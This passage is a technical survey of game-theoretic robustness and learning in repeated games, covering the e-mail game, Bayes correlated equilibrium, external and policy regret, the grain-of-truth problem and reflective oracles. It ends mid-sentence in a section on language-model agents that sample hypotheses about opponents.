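Agreement up to a high order is a natural measure of closeness for an observer who can learn only finitely many levels. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, propose a stricter measure, which counts types as close only if they behave similarly in every game. It is based on the smallest loss players would have to tolerate for an action to be rationalizable. In the original e-mail game with stag-hunt payoffs, that loss is at least 1.01 for stag however many messages arrive, but 0 under common knowledge, so the hunters never get close to common knowledge by this measure. Whole regions of similar types also have several rationalizable actions, so having more than one answer is no longer a special case.

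This measure is defined in terms of behavior, so it doesn't specify what the players have to believe. Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2010) show in *Uniform topologies on types* that it is enough for beliefs to be similar to the same degree at every level. Their condition generalizes common p-belief, an idea from Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. Roughly, a fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on.

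*Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) uses a closely related condition to find exactly when a risky action is rationalizable in a simple coordination game. For the stag hunt, the result requires common belief in the ordinary payoffs at a level of at least 3/4. This explains why the stag equilibrium survived when each hunter had an 80% chance of being ordinary but not when the chance was 70%.

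The e-mail hunters fail this test because of the confirmations. If the computers sent only the first message, a first hunter who saw a stag would be 99% sure that the second had received it. Going for the stag would then give the first hunter an expected payoff of 3.96 if the second responded to the message by going for it too. A second hunter who received the message would be certain that the first had seen the stag, so going for the stag would again be an equilibrium.

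### Limits on what players consider possible

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris also use a narrower set of nearby models, but they restrict the prior, requiring that the players started out nearly certain of the actual payoffs. Hare can still win under this restriction. If the prior chance of there being no stag is 1% and messages go missing 0.1% of the time, a second hunter who hears nothing puts the chance of no stag at 91%, and the induction goes through. The version with tame stags fails, because if tame stags are rare and most messages go missing, silence is only weak evidence of a tame stag. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach when the players did start from a known prior, but strangers may not have one.

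Another objection is that the richness condition, by allowing doubt about every assumption concerning payoffs, sets an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings (Penta, 2013). If the hunters have common knowledge that no stag is tame, for instance, nothing can start the chain that makes stag the only rationalizable action, but the possibility of an empty forest can still start the chain that makes hare the only one.

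The chains also assume that players can follow them. A hunter who reasons through only ten steps cannot distinguish 50 messages from common knowledge, and may reasonably go for the stag if they expect the other hunter to do the same. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, argue that if we allow for a little naivety, having several rationalizable actions can be a robust result. Guesses in the two-thirds game suggest that many people stop reasoning after a few steps. But this reply replaces an assumption about distant beliefs with one about how far the opponent reasons, and leaves both actions open.

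### Predictions that hold whatever the players know

A modeler can ask which conclusions hold for every set of beliefs instead of defending one set. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, hold fixed the actions, the payoffs and a common prior over the facts, but let the players have any private information about those facts and about each other.

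Checking every possible information structure separately would be hopeless. Their solution is to imagine a mediator who knows the facts and privately recommends an action to each player. Let μ(a, θ) be the probability that the facts are θ and the mediator recommends the actions a. This is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if μ agrees with the prior over θ and, for every player i, recommendation aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′,

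Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over a₋ᵢ and θ. The condition means that no player gains by disobeying. Bergemann and Morris show that these distributions are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under some information structure.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the forest contains a stag. A hunter obeys a recommendation to go for the stag only if there is at least a 75% chance that the stag exists and the other hunter is going for it too. Both are true at most 60% of the time, so the mediator can recommend stag at most 0.6/0.75 = 80% of the time. It reaches this limit by recommending stag to both hunters whenever there is one, and half the time when there isn't.

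So whatever the hunters know, each goes for the stag between 0% and 80% of the time. Each earns between 3 and 3.6 on average, because hunting hare guarantees 3 and perfect coordination yields 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. Knowing something about the hunters' information can narrow the range of outcomes. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, prove that the set of possible outcomes shrinks as the players' minimum information improves. For example, if both hunters can see whether there is a stag, the upper limit on how often each goes for it falls from 80% to 60%.

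These ranges are reliable forecasts for an outside observer, but a hunter still has to choose an action. The ranges also depend on the common prior. Bergemann and Morris's 2017 paper shows that without a common prior, stag can be rationalizable even if the hunters consider a real stag very unlikely, as long as each thinks it possible, thinks it possible that the other does too, and so on.

### What to check in a model

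A modeler should first find all the rationalizable actions. If there is only one, sufficiently small changes in beliefs will not alter it, even by the loose measure that Weinstein and Yildiz use. If there are several, three further checks can show what the chosen answer depends on:

- **Payoffs:** For each action, look for a situation that would make it dominant, such as an empty forest or a tame stag. Ruling that situation out requires a reason to think that the players have common knowledge that it cannot happen.
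- **Information:** Find out how the players learned the facts. An announcement that both can see the other hearing may create common belief above the required level, while a long exchange of private confirmations may not.
- **Missing types:** Add plausible types that the model leaves out, and see how common they must be before the answer changes.

We can apply the last check to the earlier table of types, in which an ordinary hunter thinks there is an 87.5% chance that the other is ordinary. The table leaves out doubters, who have ordinary tastes but think there is only a 60% chance that the other hunter has them too. A doubter expects at most 2.4 from hunting stag, so doubters hunt hare. If the remaining ordinary hunters think there is a 10% chance of meeting a doubter, they think the chance that the other hunts stag is at most 77.5%, and hunting stag can still be an equilibrium. If they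 think there is a 15% chance of meeting a doubter, that limit falls to 72.5%, and they should hunt hare.

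## Playing repeatedly without predicting the opponent

In a single stag hunt, a hunter needs to know the probability that the other will hunt stag, which the game does not provide. If the same two hunters meet thousands of times, the first can start without a prior about the second and shift toward whichever action would have done better so far. This method has a performance guarantee that holds against every opponent, but the guarantee can be worth very little if the opponent reacts to the first hunter's actions.

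### External regret and multiplicative weights

External regret compares a learner's total payoff with what its best single action would have earned if used in every round, with the opponent's past moves held fixed. If the learner plays aₜ and the opponent plays bₜ in round t, the external regret over T rounds is

max_a Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

A learner has "no external regret" if this total grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round shrinks toward zero.

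The best-known way to achieve this is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, also called Hedge. In the payoff form given in *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), it works as follows for N actions and a learning rate η:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Once the opponent has moved, work out the payoff r that each action would have earned, including the actions not chosen.
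4. Multiply each action's weight by e^(ηr).
5. Go back to step 2.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and η is √(8 ln N / T), the expected external regret is at most √((T/2) ln N). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Freund and Schapire. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59 in total, or 0.006 per round.

The proof tracks the total weight W. At the end, W is at least the weight of the best action, so ln W is at least η times that action's total payoff. But W starts at N, and in each round ln W rises by at most η times the learner's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Putting the two together gives

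external regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the first term large because the learner adapts slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts. The best η makes the two terms equal, which gives the bound above. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that the bound is tight for this algorithm.

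Suppose a hunter uses the algorithm for 10,000 rounds, with the stag-hunt payoffs divided by 4 to fit the range. If the other hunter always hunts stag, the first hunts stag 64% of the time after 100 rounds and 99.7% after 1,000. Over all 10,000 rounds, the first hunter earns about 118 points less than the 40,000 available. If the other hunter always hunts hare, the first learns to hunt hare too.

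In a zero-sum game, at least one fixed action would have averaged at least the game's value against whatever the opponent played, so the learner averages at least that value minus its average regret. In the earlier game with a value of 1/7, payoffs range from −2 to 3, so the regret bound is five times larger, or 294 points over 10,000 rounds. The learner averages at least 0.11 per round against any opponent, and at least 2.97 against one that always plays column one. The minimax strategy averages 0.14 in both cases.

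The proof holds however the opponent chooses its moves, as long as it doesn't see the learner's current random draw. Repetition therefore seems to remove the need for a model of the opponent.

### The tit-for-tat problem

Holding the opponent's past moves fixed ignores how the opponent would have responded to different play. Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over T rounds against it, a learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or T + 4 in total. A learner that always cooperates earns 3T.

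External regret ranks these two learners in the wrong order. The first learner faced one cooperative move followed by T − 1 defections. Cooperating throughout against those same moves would have earned only 3, so the learner has no external regret. The second faced T cooperative moves. Defecting every time against those moves would have earned 5T, so its external regret is 2T.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure they called policy regret, which takes the opponent's reactions into account. Let bₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) be the move the opponent makes in round t after the learner has played a₁ to aₜ₋₁. Policy regret is

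max_a Σ u(a, bₜ(a, …, a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁))

The first sum is what the learner would actually have earned by playing a from the start. The learner that always defects has a policy regret of 3T − (T + 4) = 2T − 4.

| Learner facing tit-for-tat | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | T + 4 | 0 | 2T − 4 |
| Always cooperates | 3T | 2T | 0 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the defector earns 10,004 points instead of 30,000. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives look bad, without finding good actions. The defector does this because its own defections make cooperation look worthless.

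Multiplicative weights has the same problem. Defecting always yields at least 1 more than cooperating, so each time the algorithm cooperates, it adds at least 1 to its regret for not always defecting. With payoffs from 0 to 5, the regret bound for 10,000 rounds is again 294, so the algorithm cooperates in at most 294 rounds on average, whoever it faces. Against tit-for-tat, that limits its expected total payoff to about 10,900. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) notes that two players without external regret end up defecting against each other, while two who play tit-for-tat do better but have external regret that grows in proportion to T.

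### Why no learner can keep policy regret low against everyone

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can minimize policy regret against every opponent, because for any learner, some opponent makes the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to T.

The proof depends only on the learner's first move. Suppose the learner has two actions and is at least as likely to start with the first as with the second. Consider an opponent that gives the learner 0 in every later round if it started with the first action and 1 in every later round if it started with the second. The learner's expected total payoff is then at least (T − 1)/2 lower than if it always played the second action. If the learner is more likely to start with the second action, an opponent with the opposite rule gives the same bound relative to always playing the first. The learner can't find out which opponent it faces until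 after its first move. Its external regret is 0 throughout, because its action in a round never affects its payoff in that round.

Such opponents need not be hostile. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) give an example in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. The learner picks the row and has these payoffs.

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
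| Right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays left as long as the learner does, but switches permanently to safe if the learner ever plays right. Another does the same with left and right reversed. The learner could earn 2 per round with either partner if it knew which one it had. Otherwise, its best option is to pick a side at random, which earns an average of 1.5 per round.

Loftin and Oliehoek show that it is still not enough to assume that the opponent forgives early mistakes. An opponent is forgiving in their sense if a learner that commits to one action forever gets the same long-run average payoff whatever happened before. In their game, both players choose one of N actions and earn 1 if they match. For any learner, they construct a forgiving opponent against which it falls short of the best fixed action by nearly ½((N − 2)/N)² per round or more. That is about 0.06 for three actions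 and 0.32 for ten.

The construction exploits a dilemma about when to stop exploring:

- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays randomly until it has probably settled. After that, the partner matches only one action, chosen because the learner is unlikely to have settled on it.
- If the learner never stops switching, the partner plays randomly for slightly longer than the learner is likely to stay with its current action, and would start matching only after that.

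In both cases, the learner would have done well if it had stuck with the right action for longer, but it never sees evidence of this. These partners are designed using knowledge of the learner's algorithm, which a real stranger would rarely have. For learners that decide at random whether to settle, the partner's strategy may not be computable. It is still unknown whether some computable learner can succeed against every computable forgiving partner.

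### Opponents with short memories

Limiting the opponent's memory makes low policy regret possible again. An opponent has memory m if its reaction depends only on the learner's last m moves. Tit-for-tat has memory 1, while an opponent that punishes the learner forever for its first move has unlimited memory.

Arora and colleagues handle such opponents by running an ordinary learning algorithm on blocks of rounds instead of single rounds. Each block has τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and the learner repeats one action throughout it. The algorithm then receives the block's average payoff as if the block had been a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block can be affected by what the learner did in the previous block. After that, the opponent behaves as it would if the learner had always played the current action.

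Against tit-for-tat, blocks of ten rounds turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a problem where cooperating is better.

| | Average payoff from a block of cooperation | Average payoff from a block of defection |
|---|---|---|
| After a block of cooperation | 3 | 1.4 |
| After a block of defection | 2.7 | 1 |

An algorithm that sees only these averages learns to cooperate, without any notion of reciprocity. Blocks of three rounds would already be long enough.

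If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, the slowed version has policy regret of at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the second term, which accounts for the rounds affected by earlier moves, but leave the algorithm with fewer blocks to learn from. When R grows like the square root of J, the best τ grows like T^(1/3) and policy regret grows like T^(2/3). For Exp3, a relative of multiplicative weights that needs only the payoff of the action it took, the main term is (m + 1)(7N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

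This guarantee is much weaker than the one for external regret. With two actions, a memory of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the main term is about 0.2 per round, or 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where payoffs have a range of 5. After a million rounds, it falls to about 0.2 points per round in the same game. The learner can run the method without knowing m, but the guarantee holds only if the blocks are longer than m, and the bound grows with m.

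*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that later work by Ofer Dekel and others established T^(2/3) as the best possible rate for learners that see only their own payoffs. The lower bound applies even if the opponent's only reaction is to penalize the learner for switching actions.

The memory limit must restrict the opponent to responding only to the learner's recent moves. Liu and colleagues show that limiting the opponent to the last few rounds of both players' moves is not enough, because the opponent can store information in its own moves. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round looks back just one round. But if the learner defects once, the opponent defects in every later round, because each of its defections triggers the next.

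They instead require that the influence of earlier rounds fade exponentially. Exact tit-for-tat fails their version of this condition, because one move by the learner changes the opponent's chance of cooperating from 1 to 0, but a tit-for-tat player that sometimes makes mistakes can satisfy it. In return, their guarantees compare the learner with both fixed actions and strategies that react to the opponent. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but caps the total size of the opponent's reactions at about √T.

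### Comparing with more than a fixed action

A learner can have low policy regret and still do poorly if every fixed action is bad. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a payoff of 1 whenever the learner switches between two actions and 0 whenever it repeats one. A learner that never switches earns at most 1 in total, while alternating would have earned 1 in every round. Its policy regret is still zero, because the other fixed action would have done no better.

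They therefore compare the learner with the best sequence of actions, a standard they call complete policy regret. Even an opponent with a short memory can make this standard unachievable. The opponent could reward the learner only after the learner has played a secret sequence of moves, and with two actions, finding a sequence of 20 takes on the order of a million rounds. If the payoff from an action depends only on how often the learner has used it in the last m rounds, and the rule never changes, complete policy regret can be as low as about mN√T. Those conditions fit a worker who tires of a repeated task better than they fit a strategic opponent, who may care about the order of moves.

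### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Policy regret looks like a stricter version of external regret, so one might expect a learner with low policy regret to have low external regret as well. Arora and colleagues' 2018 paper proves that the two can be incompatible. Its example gives the learner two actions, A and B, and these payoffs:

- 1/2 for playing A after two As
- 1 for playing B after two As
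- 0 otherwise

A learner facing this opponent cannot avoid both external regret and policy regret. Always playing A earns about T/2, and no sequence of moves does better. But with the past held fixed, B would have earned 1 in almost every round, so external regret is also about T/2. To avoid that regret, the learner must almost never play A three times in a row. Its best option is then to repeat A, A, B, which earns T/3 and leaves policy regret of about T/6.

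This opponent has no aims of its own. The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use algorithms that have low external regret and are stable, meaning that a few recent moves barely change their behavior. Multiplicative weights is one such algorithm, and if both players use it, their policy regret grows only like m√T.

However, policy regret in that theorem covers only a change in the learner's last m moves, with m fixed, so it misses what the learner could gain by teaching a slow opponent. Suppose both hunters in the stag hunt use multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds. Each starts by choosing evenly between stag and hare. Hare has the higher expected payoff against an even mixture, so both soon settle on hare, and each earns about 30,000 over the whole game. If one of them had chosen stag every time, the other would have learned to join in, and the first would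 have earned about 39,500. Changing only the last ten moves would have had almost no effect on the other hunter, so policy regret as the theorem defines it is close to zero despite the missed gain.

### Learning how the opponent reacts

Policy regret can grow more slowly than T^(2/3) if the learner can work out the opponent's reaction rule. Arora (2026) proves this in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* for multi-step games in which each player sees only part of the situation. The players repeat the game over many episodes, and the opponent's strategy in each episode depends on the last m strategies the learner used.

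The learner starts with a class of models, each describing how the world works and how the opponent reacts. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Keep the models that fit the data so far.
2. Find the strategy and the remaining model that together promise the highest payoff, and adopt that strategy.
3. Discard the first m − 1 episodes, while the opponent is still reacting to the previous strategy.
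4. Keep using the strategy until the data contradict the chosen model or a preset number of episodes has passed. This limit doubles each time.

Policy regret then grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on √T, even if the learner sees everything and the opponent never reacts.

The faster rate requires stronger assumptions. In the 2012 setting, the opponent can change its reaction rule every round, as long as its memory is short. Here the rule must stay the same, so that data from early episodes remain useful later. The opponent must also respond similarly to similar strategies, and the learner's observations must reveal enough about what is hidden. Finally, the learner's class of models must contain the true one, which means the learner starts with a partial model of the opponent.

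### What each guarantee assumes about the opponent

| Guarantee | Growth in regret | Assumption about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Low external regret | √T | It does not see the learner's current random draw |
| Low policy regret compared with fixed actions | T^(2/3) | It reacts only to the learner's last m moves |
| Low policy regret over the last m moves | √T | It uses a stable algorithm with low external regret |
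| Low policy regret compared with the best sequence | √T | Its effect on an action's payoff depends only on how often the learner used that action recently, by a fixed rule |
| Low policy regret in partially observable games | √T | It has a short memory and a fixed, smooth reaction rule from a class the learner knows |

The first guarantee requires almost no assumptions. But to conclude from low external regret that the learner did about as well as any fixed action could have done, we must assume that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner played. That assumption is reasonable for the weather, or for a large market in which the learner is a tiny participant, but poor for a single opponent who is watching the learner.

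The other guarantees rest on assumptions that the learner may be unable to check in time. For the first 1,000 rounds after a defection, an opponent that forgives after 1,000 rounds behaves exactly like one that never forgives. A learner that defects to find out which one it faces earns 2 points less per round while it waits than it would by continuing to cooperate, and the loss is permanent if the opponent never forgives.

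## Learning to predict the opponent from its play

A Bayesian player tries to work out what strategy its opponent is using, which a learner with a regret guarantee never does. The Bayesian player starts with a prior over the opponent's possible strategies for the whole repeated game, including how the opponent reacts to its moves. It updates its beliefs after each round and always plays a best response to them. This works if the prior includes the opponent's actual strategy, but such a prior is hard to write down when the opponent is learning too.

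### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players of this kind end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players see each other's moves, value later payoffs less than earlier ones, and know their own payoffs but need not know the others'. The crucial condition is that each player's prior contains a grain of truth. The simplest way to meet it is to give the others' actual strategies positive probability, however small.

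A prior can learn to predict the opponent even if it gives the opponent's true strategy only a tiny probability, w. The probability it gives to any sequence of the opponent's moves is at least w times the true probability. The logarithm of the true probability therefore never exceeds the logarithm of the predicted one by more than ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. Bad predictions widen this gap on average, so the limit on the gap also limits their average number. If w is one in a thousand, the predicted chance of a move is wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds on average, even in an endless game. If w is one in a million, that limit only doubles.

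Once a player predicts its opponent's play accurately, its best response to the prediction is nearly a best response to the actual play. If this is true of every player, their play is close to equilibrium. However, players learn only about situations that arise, so they can remain wrong about how the opponent would have reacted to moves they never made.

### Trigger strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

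Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the condition with a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategy g(t) cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, but if the other player defects first, it defects forever from the next round. The class also includes g(∞), which never defects first.

Every strategy in the class defects forever after any defection, so the best reply is then to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first. The best response to any belief about these strategies is therefore also in the class, so a prior that gives each of them positive probability contains a grain of truth.

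Suppose payoffs are those of the earlier table and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Two players have different priors:

- A hopeful player gives g(∞) a probability of 1/2, g(1) a probability of 1/4, g(2) a probability of 1/8, and so on. Its best response is g(∞).
- A wary player thinks there is a 90% chance of g(3) and a 10% chance of g(∞). It does best to defect in round 3, just before it expects the other to. This has a total discounted value of 17.0, compared with 16.2 for cooperating until the other defects. The wary player therefore uses g(2).

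If two hopeful players meet, they cooperate forever. After ten rounds, each is 99.8% sure that the other is using g(∞).

If a hopeful player meets a wary one, the wary player defects in round 3, which the hopeful player had given a one-in-six chance. From round 4 on, both defect, and both predict this with certainty. The hopeful player would have gone on cooperating, which would have been worth 30 to each of them, but the wary player never finds this out. Since g(3) and g(∞) both respond to a defection by defecting, the wary player still thinks there is a 90% chance that the hopeful player was about to defect anyway.

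Permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibrium outcomes. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that the players approach an equilibrium, but their priors determine which one.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to secure

The class of trigger strategies is unusually convenient, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat removes this convenience. Suppose a less patient player, for whom each round counts for 0.6 times as much as the last, is sure that it faces tit-for-tat. Always cooperating is worth 7.5 and always defecting 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 7.8. The player will therefore alternate, which no strategy in the enlarged class does. An opponent whose prior covers only that class gives zero probability to the strategy the player is using. We could add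 alternation to the class, but then we would also need the best responses to beliefs that include it, and so on.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. If each player's prior contains only the other's strategy in some Nash equilibrium, the condition holds, but the players have nothing to learn. A prior over all possible strategies fails because there are uncountably many, and no prior can give each a positive probability.

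In matching pennies, a player can easily fall outside its opponent's prior. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives an example in which each player believes that the other tosses a coin with an unknown bias in every round. Suppose the player who wants to match has seen six heads in ten rounds. If it began by considering every bias equally likely, it now puts the chance of heads at 7/12, so it shows heads for certain. The other player reasons in the same way and also makes a definite choice, so both players are wrong to expect a random opponent.

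### Nachbar's impossibility result

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that this is not just a matter of choosing the wrong prior. His results cover repeated games like matching pennies, where no action is even weakly dominant and mixing guarantees more than any single action does. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize them, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

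- **Learnability:** Each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of actions, give another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** For every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomizing one gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

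In a simplified version of the argument, the matcher has a deterministic plan. Swapping heads and tails in that plan gives the opponent a strategy that mismatches it every time, and a class with the symmetry property has to include this strategy. If the matcher learns to predict an opponent who uses this strategy, the best response is to match. But the matcher's plan never matches this opponent, so the matcher either fails to learn or fails to respond well to what it has learned. The purity condition extends the argument to matchers who randomize.

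### Foster and Young's impossibility result

Foster and Young's own result places no restrictions on the players' priors or on how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the players win different treats depending on how the coins land. For example, the matcher wins an ice cream cone for two heads and a milkshake for two tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. These tastes are drawn at random once, from a continuous range, and the players then repeat the game forever.

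Consider first players who care only about the current round:

1. If both players make definite choices, they cannot both have predicted well. A matcher who expected the other's move would match it, and an opponent who expected the matcher's move would avoid it.
2. At least one of them must therefore randomize. A rational player does this only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff.
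3. That almost never happens. Suppose a matcher values a win on heads at 1.1 and everything else as in the original table. It is indifferent only if it puts the chance of heads at exactly 20/41, or about 48.8%. At 49% it shows heads for certain.
4. A player's prediction depends on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. In any round, only finitely many sequences of moves could have occurred, so it has only finitely many possible predictions. The chance that a taste from a continuous range makes one of them exactly right is zero.

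Foster and Young prove that the problem remains for a class of such games when players care about the future. With probability one, some player never learns to predict, meaning its average squared error does not shrink to zero. Play does not settle near equilibrium either. According to the abstract of the published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

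An outside observer may still see regular behavior. In fictitious play, each player best responds to the past frequencies of the other's moves, and in games like matching pennies the overall frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium. Players can also have beliefs that are right on average across all the opponents they might have met. Harsanyi relied on such beliefs when he explained mixing as the result of tiny private bonuses. Foster and Young go further and require players to accurately predict the particular opponent they face.

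### Reflective oracles

No computer program can learn to predict every strategy that a program can carry out, so the class of all such strategies does not solve the grain of truth problem. Given any predictor, another program can run it in each round, find the move it gives the lower probability, and play that move. The predictor therefore never learns to predict that program's moves.

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a theoretical device that avoids this problem. An oracle is an imaginary source of answers that programs can consult. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs heads with a probability above p. The program may toss coins, and it may consult the oracle itself. The oracle follows these rules:

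- If the probability of heads is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.
- If the program might run forever without an output, the oracle treats the missing probability as belonging to heads, tails or some mixture of the two.

Leike and colleagues test this on a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output heads with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would always output tails. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output heads. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer at random, so there is no contradiction. No other probability of answering yes works. If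 the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, heads would have a probability of 40%, and the only correct answer would be no.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. Let V(H) and V(T) be the values of heads and tails to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs heads with probability

(V(H) − V(T) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If one action is better, the answer identifies it. If they are equally good, the oracle's random answer makes the choice. In matching pennies between two such agents who care only about the current round, the only consistent odds are 50–50. Earlier, a player who was indifferent had no reason of its own to mix in the equilibrium proportions. Here the oracle provides the proportions.

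The strategies that programs can carry out using a given reflective oracle form a class that solves the grain of truth problem. The class contains every ordinary computable strategy, and some prior over the whole class has a best response that is also in the class.

### What oracle players learn in known and unknown games

Leike and colleagues published the first formal solution of this kind in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, found that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supplied one. They consider a repeated game with computable payoffs in which each player knows its own payoffs, has a prior that covers the whole oracle class, and plays a best response. For any margin ε, play eventually comes within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating.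 In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time.

Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out because the oracle class violates purity. The class contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the move program number t would make and then makes the opposite move. No deterministic strategy in the class can, in every round, make a move that this strategy might make.

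Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it requires payoffs from a continuous range, and almost all numbers in such a range are uncomputable. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs so that two actions are exactly equal in value. The restriction to computable payoffs is mild in practice, since it allows any payoff that someone could write down, but exact ties are harder to imagine outside the theory.

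Knowing the game is important. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and its opponent always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, although it could win them all by always showing heads, and its opponent could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither changes, because each has a prior under which any departure from its routine would probably lead to a payoff of 0 forever. This is false, but they never find out because they never depart from their routines.

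Thompson sampling gets around this by making the players experiment. Here it works as follows:

1. Draw one hypothesis about the game and the other players at random, with the probability that current beliefs give it.
2. Follow the best strategy for that hypothesis until only a small fraction of the discounted future remains. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the last and the fraction is 1%, this takes 44 rounds.
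3. Update beliefs, reduce the fraction and draw again.

Wyeth and colleagues show that if all players do this, then for any ε, the probability that each plays within ε of a best response approaches 1. The result holds for any computable game with several players, even one that never repeats, and the players need not know at first that anyone else exists.

However, this standard judges a player only on its play from the current point on. A Thompson sampler that defects as an experiment and triggers permanent punishment still meets the standard if it then responds as well as it can to the punishment. As with policy regret, some mistakes do so much lasting harm that learning from them can't make up for it.

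### The costs of the oracle solution

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer. But the program cannot compute how close its current guess is, so an agent that has to move at a set time may act on a bad guess.

The guarantees also set no deadline for learning, since the earlier calculation limits the average number of bad predictions but not when they occur. Under a common choice of prior, a strategy whose shortest program is n bits long has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is an average of about 35,000 rounds with an error of 0.1 or more.

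The most demanding assumption is that all players consult the same oracle. In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter goes for the stag if the oracle reports that the other will do so with probability above 3/4. An oracle can consistently answer yes about both hunters or no about both. The hunters therefore coordinate if they share an oracle, but one can go for the stag alone if their oracles differ. Assuming a shared oracle presupposes some agreement between the players, much as assuming a common prior does.

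Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, which are connected in a way that two strangers are not. The assumption is more natural when an agent predicts itself. They use an oracle to construct an agent that chooses each action by predicting its own later behavior instead of planning it.

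### Language models that sample a hypothesis

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) asks whether language models can reach equilibrium without special training. Kang cites evidence that they update their beliefs from what they observe in a roughly Bayesian way but don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Kang therefore models them as sampling one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from their current beliefs and playing a best response to it.

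An agent that is fairly sure of its opponent loses little by sampling. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss compared with a best response to the full belief is at most the chance that two independent samples from that belief would differ. That chance is 18% if the agent gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10%, and about 2% if it gives them 99% and 1%. The expected loss can be much smaller than this bound. A hunter who is 80% sure that the other will hunt stag would, by sampling, hunt stag 80% of the time and expect 3.16, compared with 3.2 from always hunting stag.

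Kang proves that agents using this rule eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium for the rest of the game, under three main assumptions:

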